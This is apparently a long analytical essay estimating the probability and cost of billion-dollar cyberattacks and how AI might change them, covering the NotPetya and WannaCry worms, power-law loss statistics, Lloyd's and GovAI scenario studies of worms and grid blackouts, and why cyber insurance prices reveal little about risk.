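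That total could be too high, because some of the lost sales went to competitors or happened later. The cosmetics maker Beiersdorf, for example, said €35 million of its sales had moved from one quarter to the next. The total could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where about 75% of infections occurred. When Halstead and Righetti adjusted for these omissions, they got about $17 billion.

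They also made a cruder estimate. Ukraine's finance minister said the worm had cost 0.5% of national output, or about $560 million, which is about $1,100 for each of roughly 500,000 infected computers. Scaling this cost up for richer countries gives a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion. However, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations", and the number of infections comes from one anonymous expert. The often-quoted figure of $10 billion came from Tom Bossert, a White House adviser at the time of the attack, and no public calculation supports it.

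The evidence on WannaCry is weaker still. Halstead and Righetti reached an upper limit of $4 billion by assuming that each infected computer cost victims as much as in the NotPetya attack, about $17,000. The real cost was probably lower, because WannaCry did less damage to each machine and victims could sometimes recover their files. Halstead and Righetti also reached a lower figure of about $1 billion by taking an estimate that the attack cost English hospitals £6 million and scaling it up to the world, but they have little confidence in this result. The British government estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million, about 15 times the £6 million estimate.

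NotPetya therefore cost more than $1 billion by every method, but WannaCry may only just have reached that level.

### Johansmeyer's list of catastrophes

For the longer history, Halstead and Righetti use a dataset compiled by Tom Johansmeyer. It covers 21 attacks since 1998 that hit a significant number of companies and cost more than $800 million each, according to at least one public source. Seventeen were worms. Where sources disagree, Johansmeyer uses the highest figure, because he wants to show that cyber risk is lower than many people claim even on the high estimates.

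Some of those estimates are hard to believe. The list puts the damage at $65 billion for SoBig, a 2003 email worm, and $67 billion for MyDoom, a 2004 worm. Each figure is more than six times the one for NotPetya, although neither worm destroyed data. At a congressional hearing in November 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One source put the damage from the 1999 Melissa worm at more than $1 billion, while its creator's plea agreement gave a figure of more than $80 million.

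Johansmeyer acknowledges that information about the methods behind the estimates is "virtually non-existent". Many of the largest figures came from Mi2g, a security firm that used a secret model and, according to its critics, benefited from the publicity that large numbers attracted. Its data imply that yearly damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while an annual survey of American organisations found only 1.6-fold growth. If Mi2g's 1999 figure is right but damage grew at the survey's rate, major attacks cost about $4 billion in 2003 instead of $120 billion.

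These errors don't undermine Johansmeyer's argument about the past, because if the old losses were a tenth of what he lists, cyber catastrophes have been even smaller than he claims. But the errors make the dataset nearly useless for estimating how losses have changed over time. The dataset is better evidence of how often major worms appeared, because independent sources confirm that many of them infected hundreds of thousands or millions of computers.

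### From two worms to a yearly rate

Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms from 2009 to 2025 that each cost at least $1 billion, and they estimate the probability of such an attack at around 13% a year. The period is 17 years, counting both end years, so the rate is 2/17, or about 0.12 a year.

Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A common way to express the uncertainty is an exact 95% interval from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they are independent and their rate is steady. For two worms in 17 years, the interval runs from 0.24 to 7.22 expected worms over the same period. The chance of seeing two or more worms is 2.5% at the lower limit, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is 2.5% at the upper limit.

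Dividing by 17 gives a yearly rate of about 1% to 42%. The data are compatible with anything from one such worm every 70 years to one every two and a half years.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because the worms were not independent. They used the same leaked exploit and appeared 46 days apart. If they count as one event, the rate falls to 0.06 a year, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.33.

The choice of events also matters. CSIS's *Who Pays?* reports that a data breach cost the credit company Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, at least $575 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. Those costs total about $1.8 billion, although the settlements are transfers and the improvements presumably had some value. North Korea's $1.5 billion theft from Bybit is another loss above the threshold that did not involve a worm.

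| Events counted | Number | Years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-damaging worms, 2009–2025 | 2 | 17 | 0.12 |
| The same, if WannaCry cost just under $1 billion | 1 | 17 | 0.06 |
| The two worms and the Bybit theft | 3 | 17 | 0.18 |
| The two worms, Bybit and Equifax | 4 | 17 | 0.24 |
| Data-damaging worms on Johansmeyer's list, 1999–2025 | 4 | 27 | 0.15 |

The broader counts also leave out some large losses, such as the 2024 ransomware attack on the medical billing company Change Healthcare, which cost its parent company, UnitedHealth, more than $2 billion. The figure of 0.12 is a reasonable starting point for the risk from worms, but it is probably too low for the risk of any loss above $1 billion.

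### How little a quiet year shows

If AI has tripled the rate of billion-dollar worms from 0.12 to 0.36 a year, the probability of a year without one has fallen from 89% (exp(−0.12)) to 70% (exp(−0.36)). Such a year is only about 21% less likely than before, so it is weak evidence against the tripling.

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence by the ratio of the two probabilities. Each quiet year multiplies the odds of a tripling by exp(−0.24), or about 0.79. Ten-to-one evidence against a tripling would therefore take ln(10)/0.24 = 9.6 quiet years in a row, and the same evidence against a doubling would take 19. The table shows how someone who began with even odds should revise them.

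| Quiet years in a row | Probability if the rate is 0.12 | Probability if the rate is 0.36 | Chance that the rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 70% | 44% |
| 3 | 70% | 34% | 33% |
| 5 | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 30% | 3% | 8% |

A disaster would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 30% at the higher rate and 11% at the lower, so seeing one would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 73%. Roughly four quiet years would cancel that out. One year with a disaster would still be far from proof, because about one year in nine would have one even without AI.

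Years without a worm can rule out very large increases in the rate. If AI had raised it to three worms a year, the chance of a year without any would be only about 5%. A doubling or tripling would still matter a great deal to governments and insurers, but worms are so rare that they could not detect such a change from worm losses before AI companies had released many new generations of models.

### The tail exponent

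Because billion-dollar losses are so rare, statisticians also study smaller losses and estimate how quickly the probability falls as the size grows. The simplest curve for this is a *power law*. If L is the size of a loss and u is a minimum size, then for any x above u:

P(L > x) = (u/x)^α

A smaller *tail exponent* α means a heavier tail. If α is 1, a loss ten times larger is ten times rarer. If α is 0.7, it is only about five times rarer, since 10^0.7 is about 5.

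The average loss is the minimum size plus the area under this curve:

average = u + ∫ (u/x)^α dx, with x running from u to infinity

If α is greater than 1, the average equals αu/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. We can see why by dividing the losses into bands of $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million and so on. Losses in each band are ten times as large as in the band before but 10^α times as rare, so each band's contribution to the average is 10^(1−α) times the previous one's. With an exponent of 1.5, each band contributes about a third as much as the last, so the sum is finite. With an exponent of 1, every band contributes the same amount, and with 0.7, each contributes about twice as much as the last, so in both cases the sum grows without limit.

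Real losses are limited by how much there is to destroy, so in practice an exponent below 1 means that the average depends mainly on the largest possible loss. Suppose losses start at $1 million with an exponent of 0.7, and any loss above a ceiling counts as equal to the ceiling. The average is about $50 million if the ceiling is $10 billion, $100 million if it is $100 billion and $210 million if it is $1 trillion. Thousands of ordinary losses would not show which ceiling is right.

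To estimate the exponent, researchers usually ignore small losses, which may follow a different pattern. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, justifies this. It shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same family of curves. A common method, the Hill estimator, divides each loss above the threshold by the threshold and averages the natural logarithms of the results. The estimated exponent is one divided by that average.

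When the tail exponent α is estimated from n losses above the threshold, the standard error is roughly α/√n. If 50 losses give an estimate of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.15. The average loss is finite only if α is above 1, so researchers couldn't tell from this estimate whether it is finite. A lower threshold would give them more data, but some of the added losses might not belong to the tail.

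### What researchers have found

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, examined 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the US, between 2000 and November 2008. They measured each breach by the number of people's records involved, not by its cost. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. A breach above that threshold therefore had about a 4% chance of exceeding 7 million records. A curve with an extra parameter did not fit these large breaches significantly better.

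They also found that the number of reported breaches grew faster than exponentially until July 2006 and then levelled off, while the mix of large and small breaches stayed almost the same. This is relevant to the objection that cheaper attacks would mostly add small incidents, because very large breaches became more common in about the same proportion as breaches overall. However, this is only one historical case, and stolen records are a different kind of harm from destroyed computers.

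A heavy tail can also make a stable danger appear to be growing. As more breaches occur, some will be larger than any before. Maillart and Sornette calculate that with an exponent of 0.7, the total number of stolen records grows roughly as time to the power 1.4. Doubling the period would multiply the total by about 2.6, even if breaches were no more frequent. A rising total is therefore weak evidence that attackers have become more capable.

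Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches were about 20 times as big among organisations with ten times as many employees. They also inferred that once an intruder was inside an organisation, stealing many records took about as much effort as stealing a few. If that still holds, an AI agent that improves only at breaking in could cause large losses as well as small ones.

Later researchers agreed that the tail is heavy but chose different curves. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) summarises two of these approaches. Edwards and colleagues (2016) modelled breach sizes with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, and the number of breaches with a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than the Poisson. Wheatley and colleagues, in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*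 (2015), fitted the large breaches with a power law with both a minimum and a maximum size. Both curves for breach size have a finite average, so whether the average is infinite depends partly on the choice of curve.

The choice between a power law and a log-normal curve matters most for losses larger than any on record. Both curves could, for example, put one loss in 10 above $10 million and one in 100 above $300 million. The power law would then put about one loss in 1,100 above $10 billion, and the log-normal curve about one in 3,000. Above $100 billion, the figures would be about one in 5,100 and one in 51,000. A few hundred ordinary losses could fit both curves equally well.

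Published exponents for the cost of attacks are also low. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses, from Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020). It also gives about 0.9 for one French insurer's marine losses and about 1 for a set of fire losses, so cyber losses seem to have an unusually heavy tail even compared with other insured losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) studied monetary losses from 2008 to 2020 and found exponents mostly below 1, regardless of business sector or type of cyber risk.

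The next table combines these exponents with the base rate of 0.12 losses above $1 billion per year, or one every 8.3 years, assuming that a power law holds for all larger losses.

| Tail exponent | Average gap between losses above $10 billion | Average gap between losses above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33 years | 130 years |
| 0.7 | 42 years | 210 years |
| 1.0 | 83 years | 830 years |
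| 1.5 | 260 years | 8,300 years |

One loss of about $10 billion in 17 years fits the first two rows reasonably well, but a single event isn't enough to determine the exponent. The last column is much less reliable because $100 billion, OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, is about ten times the largest loss on record. Companies might limit the damage by disconnecting their computers once an attack became that large, and then the power law would overstate the risk. Losses from a worm might also follow a different pattern from losses from the single-company breaches that dominate some of these datasets.

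### When capabilities change

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the period that produced the data. The history of worms shows how badly that assumption can fail. Johansmeyer's list contains 13 major worms between 1999 and 2004, more than two a year. At that rate, there would have been about 45 between 2005 and 2025, but the list contains only four from that period.

Halstead and Righetti attribute the fall to better security. Most early worms spread by email, and by 2004 Microsoft's filters were blocking more than 90% of unwanted mail. Microsoft had also begun releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, citing worms as the reason. The rate fell by about 90%, and a statistician with only the data up to 2004 could not have foreseen it. If AI makes powerful exploits cheap, the rate could rise just as unexpectedly.

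Halstead and Righetti estimate that the EternalBlue exploit cost the NSA between about $180,000 and $910,000 to develop, mostly in salaries. An individual professional hacker, who can spend up to $10,000 on an operation, could not have afforded it. The base rate of 0.12 comes from years when very few groups could pay for such an exploit. If AI reduced the cost to a few thousand dollars, tens of thousands of people could afford one, and the old rate would no longer be a good estimate.

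Other changes make the old rate too high. EternalBlue gave full control of a computer by itself, whereas an attacker today would probably need a chain of three or four exploits to do the same. One exploit broker's highest offer has risen from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million, which suggests that the most powerful exploits have become harder to find, although they may also have become more valuable to buyers. Leaving AI aside, the forecast rate should therefore probably be below 0.12.

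CSIS reports that the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Many of the losses in the older datasets occurred when slow patching was much less dangerous.

A change in the rate of disasters would take many years to detect, so it makes sense to watch for changes in their causes. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to search a Google database of zero-days that attackers had used. They found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025. If the rate had been constant, the chance of five or more of the nine falling in the final year would be about 1%. Nobody outside GovAI has checked the classification. The known developers were states, surveillance companies and a well-known security researcher, so the increase is not evidence that criminals can now write such exploits.

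### The argument from modest losses

In 2025 Halstead told Transformer that his team at GovAI leaned towards "cyber-chill" views, partly because past damage had been so small. He said that very large attacks, apart from NotPetya, usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A US government review that he and Righetti later cited supports this. Apart from the two worms, the costliest attacks it found were the theft from the Office of Personnel Management, at $760 million, and a breach at the health insurer Anthem, at $376 million.

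The two worms together cost about $11 billion over 17 years, or roughly $650 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of 1% of the world's yearly output. If AI only tripled the average loss, it would still be small compared with many ordinary economic problems.

Schneier was also calm about the danger, telling the same publication, "I'm not worried." He thought AI's overall effect on attack and defence was still unclear, and said early attempts to have AI break into a network had produced results that "aren't great". He expected AI to improve at both attack and defence, and imagined that within ten years programming tools would find and fix flaws before software was released. His comment about AI's ability to break into networks was reasonable in 2025 but is now out of date, since OpenAI's models have taken over AISI's hardened network without human help. His expectation about defence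 could still prove right.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, replied that nobody has used language models in this way before, "so there isn't a database for it", and that people may feel safer than they are. She also argued that society cannot wait for something to go wrong and then correct it, because the first failure could be very bad.

The statistics support part of her reply. In early June 2017, the record since 2009 contained one billion-dollar worm, and average damage was a little over $100 million a year. By the end of the month, NotPetya had raised that average to more than $1 billion. When the tail exponent is below 1, the average of past losses is usually lower than the true long-run average, because the largest losses are too rare to have happened yet.

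But a lack of data doesn't show that the risk is high. Véliz gave no reason to expect a particular kind of disaster, and her argument would apply equally to many new technologies that turned out to be fairly safe. To show that the risk is high, one would need to explain how AI would change the rate or size of losses.

Halstead has since tried to provide one. In a 2026 report, he and Righetti keep the modest base rate, with expected damage from major worms on the order of $1 billion a year, but conclude that this could rise by billions of dollars a year if AI enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to write elite exploits. In 2025 he had called the ability to break into the most secure systems "very close to AGI", meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The 2026 report concerns a narrower skill, and he and Righetti now find it difficult to rule out that a model like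 Mythos, released openly and without safeguards, would give hackers that much help. They had not tested Mythos's exploits in depth, and at the time of writing nobody had released such a version. His argument from past losses still holds if only a few organisations can write these exploits, but it is much weaker if AI makes them widely available.

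## Scenario studies of the worst attacks, and how insurers treat them

A $100 billion cyberattack would be about ten times as costly as any on record, so past losses can't show how one might happen. Researchers and insurers instead build scenarios, in which they choose an attack and estimate how many systems it would hit, how long those systems would be down, how much each failure would cost, and how much the victims' customers would lose.

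The result is an estimate of what the attack would cost if it happened, not of how likely it is. The errors can also compound. If a total is the product of four numbers and each could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be off by a factor of 16.

### WannaCry without the kill switch

Halstead and Righetti estimated what the worst versions of the 2017 worms would have cost in that year. For WannaCry, they assumed that there was no kill switch, that nobody had installed the patch, and that infections kept doubling about every 1.2 hours, as they had at first. After t more hours:

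infections = 230,000 × 2^(t/1.2)

They also assumed that damage grew in proportion to infections, starting from $2 billion for the actual attack. The last column of the table adds a correction that they describe but do not calculate. The correction uses a standard S-curve, in which growth slows as the worm runs out of new computers to infect, and a total of about 400 million vulnerable computers.

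| Extra hours | Infections with constant doubling | Implied damage | Infections on an S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 million | $6 billion | 0.7 million |
| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion | 7 million |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion | 23 million |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion | 65 million |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion | 150 million |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion | 210 million |

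Halstead and Righetti don't believe the last damage estimate, which is nearly 5% of the world's yearly output and requires more infections than there were vulnerable computers. But the S-curve alone only halves the number of infections after 13 hours, and the worm would still reach 90% of vulnerable computers after about 17 hours.

Defenders' response matters more. As news of the attack spread, more and more companies would disconnect their computers and install the patch. Halstead and Righetti think this makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. An attacker could try to prevent this response by delaying the payload until the worm had spread widely, but that would make the worm harder to write.

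Damage would also grow more slowly than infections. A company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the other 90% adds much less damage. Technicians who have worked out how to clean one machine can use the same method on the next. If damage grew with the square root of infections, an assumption chosen for illustration, 444 million infections would cost about $88 billion instead of $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti guess that this effect makes damage above $100 billion less plausible. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how damage grows with infections, and the 2017 attacks provide little evidence about that.

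The security company Kryptos Logic claimed that WannaCry's kill switch had blocked 14 million to 16 million infections, although this count includes repeat infections of the same machines. At the cost per machine assumed in the table, 15 million infections would have caused about $130 billion of damage.

Halstead and Righetti also extrapolated from NotPetya in two ways. If it had cost every country 0.5% of its output, the share that Ukraine lost according to its finance minister, the total would have been $408 billion. If it had destroyed 5% of the world's roughly 2 billion computers, and each had cost $500 to replace, the damage would have been $50 billion, excluding lost business. Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion for this estimate, which doesn't match the inputs they list.

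### The Bashe scenarios

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a more detailed set of worm scenarios in 2019. In Halstead and Righetti's summary of these "Bashe" scenarios, an employee opens an infected email. The worm then spreads through the company's network and forwards the email to everyone in the infected machines' address books.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices running a targeted operating system | 43% | 97% | 97% |
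| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted | about 30 million | about 60 million | about 73 million |
| Backups deleted | No | No | Yes |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

Lloyd's gave each industry a vulnerability score, based on its past experience of ransomware and the quality of its defences, and used the scores to estimate how many companies the worm would enter and how far it would spread inside them. In the median infected company, it encrypts about 15% of computers. (Halstead and Righetti inferred the numbers of computers for S2 and X1 from the number in S1.)

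Ransom payments make up very little of the loss. Each victim faces a demand of $700 per device, but payment unlocks only 4% of the devices. Lost productivity and consumption account for $50 billion of the $59 billion direct loss in S1. That $50 billion depends on how long companies stay out of action, and Halstead and Righetti could not tell how Lloyd's had estimated the duration.

Lloyd's may have underestimated the indirect losses. It calculated them from data on trade between industries, and they come to about 45% of the direct losses. Crosignani and colleagues found that the customers of companies infected by NotPetya lost about four times as much as the companies themselves. With that ratio, S1 would cost about $300 billion. But NotPetya hit shipping and delivery companies, whose customers depend on them unusually heavily. In a much wider attack, many customers would also be infected,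 and counting their losses as both direct and indirect would exaggerate the total.

The scenarios also assume a much lower cost per infected computer, about $2,600 to $2,800, compared with Halstead and Righetti's estimate of $17,000 for NotPetya. At $17,000 each, the 30 million infections in S1 would cost $510 billion. Halstead and Righetti take the lower figure as some evidence that their own extrapolations are too high. This evidence is fairly weak because Lloyd's figure comes from a model, not a real attack.

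The scenarios could also underestimate how far an attack spreads inside a company. After consulting experts, Lloyd's set an upper limit of about 40% of a company's computers, but NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70% at the Ukrainian post office, which had tried to shut its systems down. A worm that spreads without anyone opening an email could also enter more companies than the emailed one in the scenarios.

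Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case worm in 2017 could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. They use a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion for an attack today. They treat the top of the range as a rough limit because security has improved since 2017, so a new worm would need to be more complex to get past current defences.

The upper limit applies only to worms that cannot rewrite their own code after release, because Halstead and Righetti excluded the others from their study. Current defences might limit the damage less if an AI agent could direct a worm and change its behaviour when security software began to block it. AI could also prevent coding errors like those that hampered WannaCry. The range is therefore better suited to a worm written with AI's help than to one that AI controls as it spreads.

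### Why elite exploits are the bottleneck

The worm in the Bashe scenarios gets into a company by tricking an employee. A worm like WannaCry instead needs an elite exploit, which Halstead and Righetti consider much harder to obtain than anything else such a worm requires. Their main evidence is that both major worms appeared after the 2017 exploit leak.

Prices support this view. A payload like those in the 2017 worms now sells for about $1,000, and the other software the attackers used was free. But brokers who supply governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. If even a small share of the 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers could write such an exploit, the supply would grow and the price would collapse.

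A sharp fall in these prices would therefore be an early sign that AI was removing the bottleneck. A similar fall may have begun in *bug bounty* programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues report that most of these programmes were reducing their payments in 2026 as powerful AI models became available. But the programmes cover flaws of every kind, so lower payments could mean that ordinary flaws have become easy to find while elite exploits remain scarce.

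Halstead and Righetti also estimated the probability that each type of attacker could develop an elite exploit within a year, and the probability that it could build the rest of a worm if someone else supplied the exploit. Multiplying the two gives the last column of this table.

| Attacker | Can develop the exploit | Can build the rest | Can do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual professional hacker | 0.1% | 8% | 0.008% |
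| Criminal group of ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 2% |
| State such as North Korea | 33% | about 100% | 33% |
| Most capable states | 95% | about 100% | 95% |

If AI supplied the exploit but helped with nothing else, the last column would rise to match the one before it. The probability would increase a thousandfold for individual professionals, about 17-fold for criminal groups and threefold for a state like North Korea, but barely change for the most capable states. Halstead and Righetti assume that everyone in a class of attackers is equally capable, so the percentages express uncertainty about the class as a whole. The 8%, for example, is not the share of professional hackers who could build a worm.

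The estimates for criminals are particularly uncertain, and Halstead and Righetti adjusted them to roughly match what their survey respondents said. Substantial work also remains after the exploit. Building WannaCry took between 3 and 25 person-months, depending on the assumed team size. A model that can write elite exploits would probably also be good at this work, because both tasks draw on general programming ability.

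Reluctance may hold states back more than lack of skill does. Halstead and Righetti think Russia could probably have written its own exploits in 2017 but may have preferred to save them for spying. An exploit used in a worm soon becomes known and loses most of its value. The leaked exploits were about to lose their value anyway, so Russia gave up little by using them. If AI made elite exploits plentiful, states would have less reason to save them, but they would still have to fear retaliation.

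### Blackouts

Axios' *The Big One* (2026) asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and several pointed to the vulnerability of utilities. Two studies have estimated the cost of an attack on the US power grid.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about $140 per person per day. Average US economic output is roughly $240 per person per day, so the estimate implies that a blackout would destroy a little over half of the output of the people affected.

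GovAI says a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far. That blackout would total 700 million person-days without power, which implies that the worst attack so far caused about 70,000, equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

An attacker could try to cause the blackout by physically damaging critical equipment. Or they could set off a *cascading* failure, in which the loss of some parts of the grid overloads others, and then keep operators from restoring power. GovAI found that attackers on either path are limited mainly by their capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens or even hundreds of targets, rather than by any single technical skill.

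Attacking a power grid is very different from releasing a worm, which finds its next victims by itself. Grid operators use varied equipment, so an attacker has to study many of them separately, get into each one's control systems and stay hidden until every attack is ready. One new exploit would help with only part of that work.

Coordination is so demanding because each attack must be very likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker prepares attacks on 60 targets and at least 50 must succeed to cause the blackout. If the attacks are independent, the chance of reaching 50 is only about 1.4% when each has a 70% chance of success, and about 97% when each has a 90% chance.

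The same calculation suggests that the limit could disappear quickly if AI agents became reliable at this kind of work. Agents have already made it much easier to attack many organisations at once, as in Vapor Panda's campaign against more than 200 targets. Causing a national blackout would be much harder, because the group needed only a few weak targets among the 200, whereas this attack would need most of the 60, including the well-defended ones. Real attacks would also not be independent, since many could fail together if one operator discovered the intruders and warned the others.

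GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safety measures aimed specifically at it. An AI that let unskilled people cause such a blackout would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to cause one, but fear of retaliation deters them in peacetime, so better AI might change their behaviour very little. This reasoning is persuasive for peacetime but weaker for a country already at war with the US.

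GovAI considers attacks that cost $10 billion "qualitatively easier" and thinks they may be a better threshold for action. At the larger scenario's cost per person per day, an attacker would need to cut off power to 10 million people for a week, or 100 million for most of a day. A regional attack may be easier because it requires access to fewer operators, and a short one because the attacker doesn't have to keep fighting the engineers who are restoring power. However, a short blackout may cost less per day, because businesses can make up some of the lost work afterwards.

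*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models an attack by a state-level group on one regional utility with about 500,000 customers. In a larger scenario, about a million customers lose power and direct losses run to billions of dollars. In both, the attackers want to damage public confidence without provoking full-scale retaliation. A state that feared retaliation might therefore choose an attack near the $1 billion threshold over a national blackout.

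Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies estimated much higher losses from a large blackout. In their scenario, described in Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*, hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. The economic loss is $243 billion in the mildest version and more than $1 trillion in the most severe. At the daily cost per person implied by GovAI's estimate, $243 billion equals about 18 days without power for everyone affected. The two studies therefore probably differ more about how long a blackout lasts and which later losses to include than about the cost of a day without power.

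Johansmeyer, who compiled the list of past cyber catastrophes, is sceptical of such scenarios. In *Lights Out* (2025), he writes that "the fear is real – even if the risk may not be". He questions the common expectation that a blackout would lead to riots and looting, using hurricanes as a comparison. Hurricanes regularly leave large areas without power, so they provide evidence about how people behave and how quickly engineers repair the grid. But hackers, unlike hurricanes, can strike without warning and attack again during the repairs.

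### Payment systems and shared cloud services

Losses in scenarios for the financial system are harder to estimate because they depend on how one institution's failure affects others. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that payment and trading platforms connect to billions of firms and people. Their software is complex and comes from many suppliers, which makes it hard to patch and monitor. An attacker who wants to cause broad economic damage therefore has good reason to target these platforms.

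Disruptions to these platforms can also be hard to detect and reverse. Suppose an intruder secretly changes some account balances at a large bank, and the bank discovers it three days later. By then, customers have spent the money and other banks have passed it on. Restoring a backup would recover the old balances but erase three days of genuine payments. An attack that shut the bank down for a day might be more visible but easier to repair.

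The thefts from the cryptocurrency exchanges Bybit in 2025 and Binance in 2026 show that a financial attack can cause more than $1 billion in losses without any of this. Each theft hit one company, and payment systems kept working. Central banks are concerned about events that spread further, for instance if many banks lost the same supplier or if customers rushed to withdraw money from banks that had not been attacked.

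According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the IMF found in 2024 that the largest cyber losses had grown fourfold since 2017, and it considered attacks on banks and similar firms a possible danger to the whole financial system. Because the increase came before models could carry out intrusions by themselves, it suggests that losses from the worst attacks can grow for reasons other than AI, such as companies' increasing dependence on software.

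For shared cloud services, the loss depends mostly on how long the outage lasts and how many customers can work without the service. Suppose 100,000 businesses rely on one provider and each loses $50,000 each day it is down. A one-day outage would cost $5 billion. A five-day outage would cost $25 billion, or $15 billion if half of the businesses could move to another provider after the first day. These numbers are invented, but they show that losses from a cloud attack could pass the $1 billion threshold within hours, even if the attack destroyed no data.

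Such an attack would still have to defeat the provider's defences. Cloud companies spread their services across separate data centres, employ large security teams, and can patch their own machines without waiting for customers. Everest's Williamson considers a successful attack of this kind on Microsoft's Azure extremely unlikely. Shared services may therefore reduce the number of ordinary losses, which would benefit most customers in most years, while making the rare failures larger.

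Aldasoro and colleagues recommend that regulators add AI-assisted attacks to their extreme scenarios. They also want exercises in which a software supplier is compromised and the attackers move faster than before. Such exercises can show whether a bank could keep making payments without a particular supplier, which is useful even if nobody can estimate how likely the attack is.

### Why insurers limit what they cover

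Insurers have money at stake, so their behaviour could be better evidence of risk than their scenarios. To interpret that behaviour, we need to understand how correlated losses affect an insurer.

In the earlier example, 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer that covers all the firms rarely pays more than $130 million a year, so it can collect slightly more than its average costs and keep a small reserve. If a single attack can exploit a flaw they all share, the insurer needs access to $10 billion in the year the attack happens.

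Investors want to be paid for putting that money at risk. If they want 8% a year, the insurer must collect $800 million for them on top of the $100 million for expected losses. Each firm's premium would then be $90,000, nine times its expected loss of $10,000, and few firms would pay it.

The insurer can make the policy affordable by setting a *limit*, the most it will pay on one policy. With a limit of $50,000, its largest possible total payout falls to $500 million, and the same calculation gives a premium of $4,500. The firms face the same danger as before, but they now bear 95% of the loss themselves.

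Insurers also use *exclusions*, which are causes of loss that a policy doesn't cover. After NotPetya, the drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers. They refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war, but courts in New Jersey sided with Merck. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. States carried out both of the major worm attacks of 2017, so such an exclusion could apply to the kind of attack that has caused the largest losses. Whether it applied would depend on how strongly investigators could attribute the attack to a state and how badly it affected the country.

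Insurers can pass some of the remaining risk to *reinsurers*, companies that insure insurers. This works well for storms and earthquakes, because a reinsurer can balance houses in Florida with houses in Japan. It works less well for software, because the same Windows flaw exists in both places. If a reinsurer takes a share of the cyber policies of 20 insurers, one worm might affect all 20.

A *catastrophe bond* brings in other investors, who receive high interest but lose some or all of the money they put up if a specified disaster occurs. Because these investors hold many other assets, they may accept a risk that would ruin an insurer. But a severe cyberattack could also push down the price of those assets, so cyber risk may be less attractive to them than hurricane risk, which has little connection with the stock market.

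Insurers would therefore pay only a small part of the worst losses. In the most severe version of the blackout scenario in Insurance Journal, claims come to just over $70 billion, about 7% of the economic loss. The other 93% would fall on businesses, households and governments, and that part of the risk has no market price.

### Whether low prices mean low risk

The example of the 10,000 firms suggests that low premiums for insurance against huge attacks in 2026 would not be good evidence that AI had not made such attacks much more likely. The premium in the example fell from $90,000 to $4,500 only because the insurer promised less. The price per dollar of cover, which is the price that reflects risk, stayed at 9 cents.

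Even the price per dollar changes only slightly when the danger changes. Of the 9 cents, 1 covers the 1% chance of an attack and 8 go to the investors. If AI doubled the chance to 2%, the price would rise to 10 cents, an increase of only 11%. If investors also became willing to accept 7 cents instead of 8, the price would return to 9 cents and would not show that the chance had doubled.

GlobalData's forecast of a 6.9% rise in total cyber premiums for 2026 is even harder to interpret. If insurers sold 15% more cover, the price per dollar of cover would have fallen by about 7%. That fall could come from lower risk, stronger competition or a larger supply of capital.

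Prices also reflect what insurers believe, and insurers have much the same evidence as everyone else, including a short record of billion-dollar attacks. Most insurers renew policies every year, so they can raise prices after a disaster and don't need to predict the long-run risk correctly. An insurer that charged more than its competitors because it feared a rare attack would lose customers in every year that the attack didn't happen.

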